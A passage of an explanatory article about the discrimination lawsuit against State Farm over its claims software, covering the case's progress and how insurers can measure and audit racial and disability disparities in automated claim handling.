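Controlling for claim complexity could shrink the gap a great deal, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. Suppose State Farm asks for more documents on 40% of simple claims and 70% of complicated ones, whatever the customer's race. If 80% of white customers' claims were simple and only 20% of Black customers' were, the rates would be 46% for white customers and 64% for Black customers, as in the survey. However, such a large difference in the types of claims seems unlikely.

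In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims under the Fair Housing Act and let one continue. The remaining claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a policy harms one racial group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. To win, the plaintiffs must prove a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. Kendall had to treat their factual allegations as true at this early stage, so her decision isn't a finding that the software was biased.

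The case has since moved slowly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge noted in February 2024 that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left data on all customers' claims for a second phase. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order in January 2025 and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for further evidence. According to the Clearinghouse, the parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not decided whether the suit could cover other Black customers.

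### Delay and document requests

Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. By her account, she waited more than a month for a reply, and after nearly four months State Farm agreed to pay only for repairs inside the house. Meanwhile, the leaking roof damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms.

Wynn's claim can be compared more closely with a neighbor's. In March 2022, a storm tore the roof membrane off her townhome and three attached ones. She says her white neighbor, also a State Farm customer, had similar damage and filed a claim the same day. Wynn had to provide documents and estimates that her neighbor didn't, and her claim took about three months longer. She counted at least 50 contacts with staff over more than eight months, and says State Farm covered less of her loss. One pair of claims can't establish a pattern, and the interior damage may have differed in ways not described in the complaint.

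Approval rates could not show these differences, because State Farm paid at least part of each woman's claim. An insurer also needs to compare how long claims take, how many documents it requests and what share of the loss it pays.

Extra requests can also lead people to abandon valid claims. The plaintiffs think it reasonable to assume that some Black customers give up, but offer no data. If 5% of claimants asked for documents gave up, the survey's rates would imply 23 abandoned claims per 1,000 white claimants and 32 per 1,000 Black claimants. The insurer might record these claims as withdrawn, in which case its denial rate would not include them.

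### How corrections can make the software less fair

Even if software starts equally inaccurate for two groups, the way people correct it can create a gap. Suppose each group receives 100 wrong denials, and the first group appeals two while the second appeals ten. If every appeal succeeds, the insurer's data will show five times as many errors for the second group.

An engineer who looks for patterns in these 12 reversals will mostly find problems that affect the second group. Suppose the resulting fix prevents 60% of that group's wrong denials and none of the first group's. Total wrong denials fall from 200 to 140, but the first group still has 100 while the second has 40. If appeal rates stay the same, the second group will have four successful appeals and the first will have two, so the insurer may still think it treats the second group worse.

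Fraud investigations can distort the data in a similar way. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* quotes a warning to regulators from the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Software sends investigators 5% of the first group's claims and 20% of the second's, chosen at random within each group. If the investigators catch every fraud they are sent, they will find 10 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on those results would predict four times as much fraud in the second group and flag even more of its claims.

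There is little evidence on how much appeals differ between groups. The appeal and reversal rates cited earlier compare programs, insurers and types of care, not claimants by race, income or disability. Time, illness, language and knowledge of the process could plausibly affect who appeals and who wins.

Anterior's evaluation provides the closest evidence on overrides, because each error it counts is a case where a nurse disagreed with the software. Nurses disagreed with the software at similar rates for women and men, for younger and older patients, and for both types of health plan. But this doesn't prove that the software is equally accurate for each group, because nurses may notice more of its errors in one group than in another.

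An insurer can audit random denials from each group instead of relying on who complains. If the two groups in the appeals example each had 1,000 denials, an audit of 200 from each would find about 20 wrong denials in each group. The engineer could then look for causes in both sets.

### Testing without data on race or disability

Many insurers don't know their claimants' race or disability status, but they can still test for differences by age, sex, type of plan, preferred language or neighborhood. Some may have more data than they use. According to the complaint against State Farm, the company's website lists race among the information it collects about policyholders.

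An insurer can also link addresses to census tracts, small areas for which the government publishes population figures. Suppose the insurer asks for more documents from 64% of Black claimants and 46% of white claimants. In a tract where 80% of claimants are Black and 20% are white, the overall rate would be 60.4%. In a tract where 10% are Black and 90% are white, it would be 47.8%. The gap between the tracts is 12.6 points, which is smaller than the true gap of 18 because both tracts are mixed. Dividing 12.6 by the difference in the Black share of claimants (0.7) gives the true gap of 18 points.

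This correction works only if claimants of the same race receive the same treatment in both tracts. If the software treats everyone at certain addresses as suspect, white residents there will also face more requests, and the correction will exaggerate the racial gap between individuals. The uncorrected comparison would still show that mostly Black neighborhoods face more scrutiny.

Another method estimates each person's race from their name and address. Errors in these estimates make real gaps look smaller. With the same true rates, if 80% of the people assigned to each group actually belonged to it, the measured gap would be 10.8 points instead of 18. The complaint describes testing by census tract or inferred demographics as standard and says it would cost State Farm little.

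An insurer can also test the software without demographic data by copying old claim files, changing only a name, an address or a mention of a wheelchair, and running both versions. Because a language model can give different answers to the same file, the insurer has to rerun unchanged copies too. If 10 of 500 unchanged files get a different decision and 25 of 500 altered files do, the alteration probably affects decisions. But this test doesn't detect a disadvantage that comes from real differences between files, such as thinner medical records for people who can't afford regular care.

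Health insurers can identify many but not all disabilities from diagnosis codes. Home insurers usually don't have these codes, but they can ask a random sample of claimants voluntary questions about race and disability after their claims close. An insurer would need about 1,600 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point gap in how often the groups are asked for documents, if the rates are near 50%. Claimants who gave up in frustration may be the least likely to reply.
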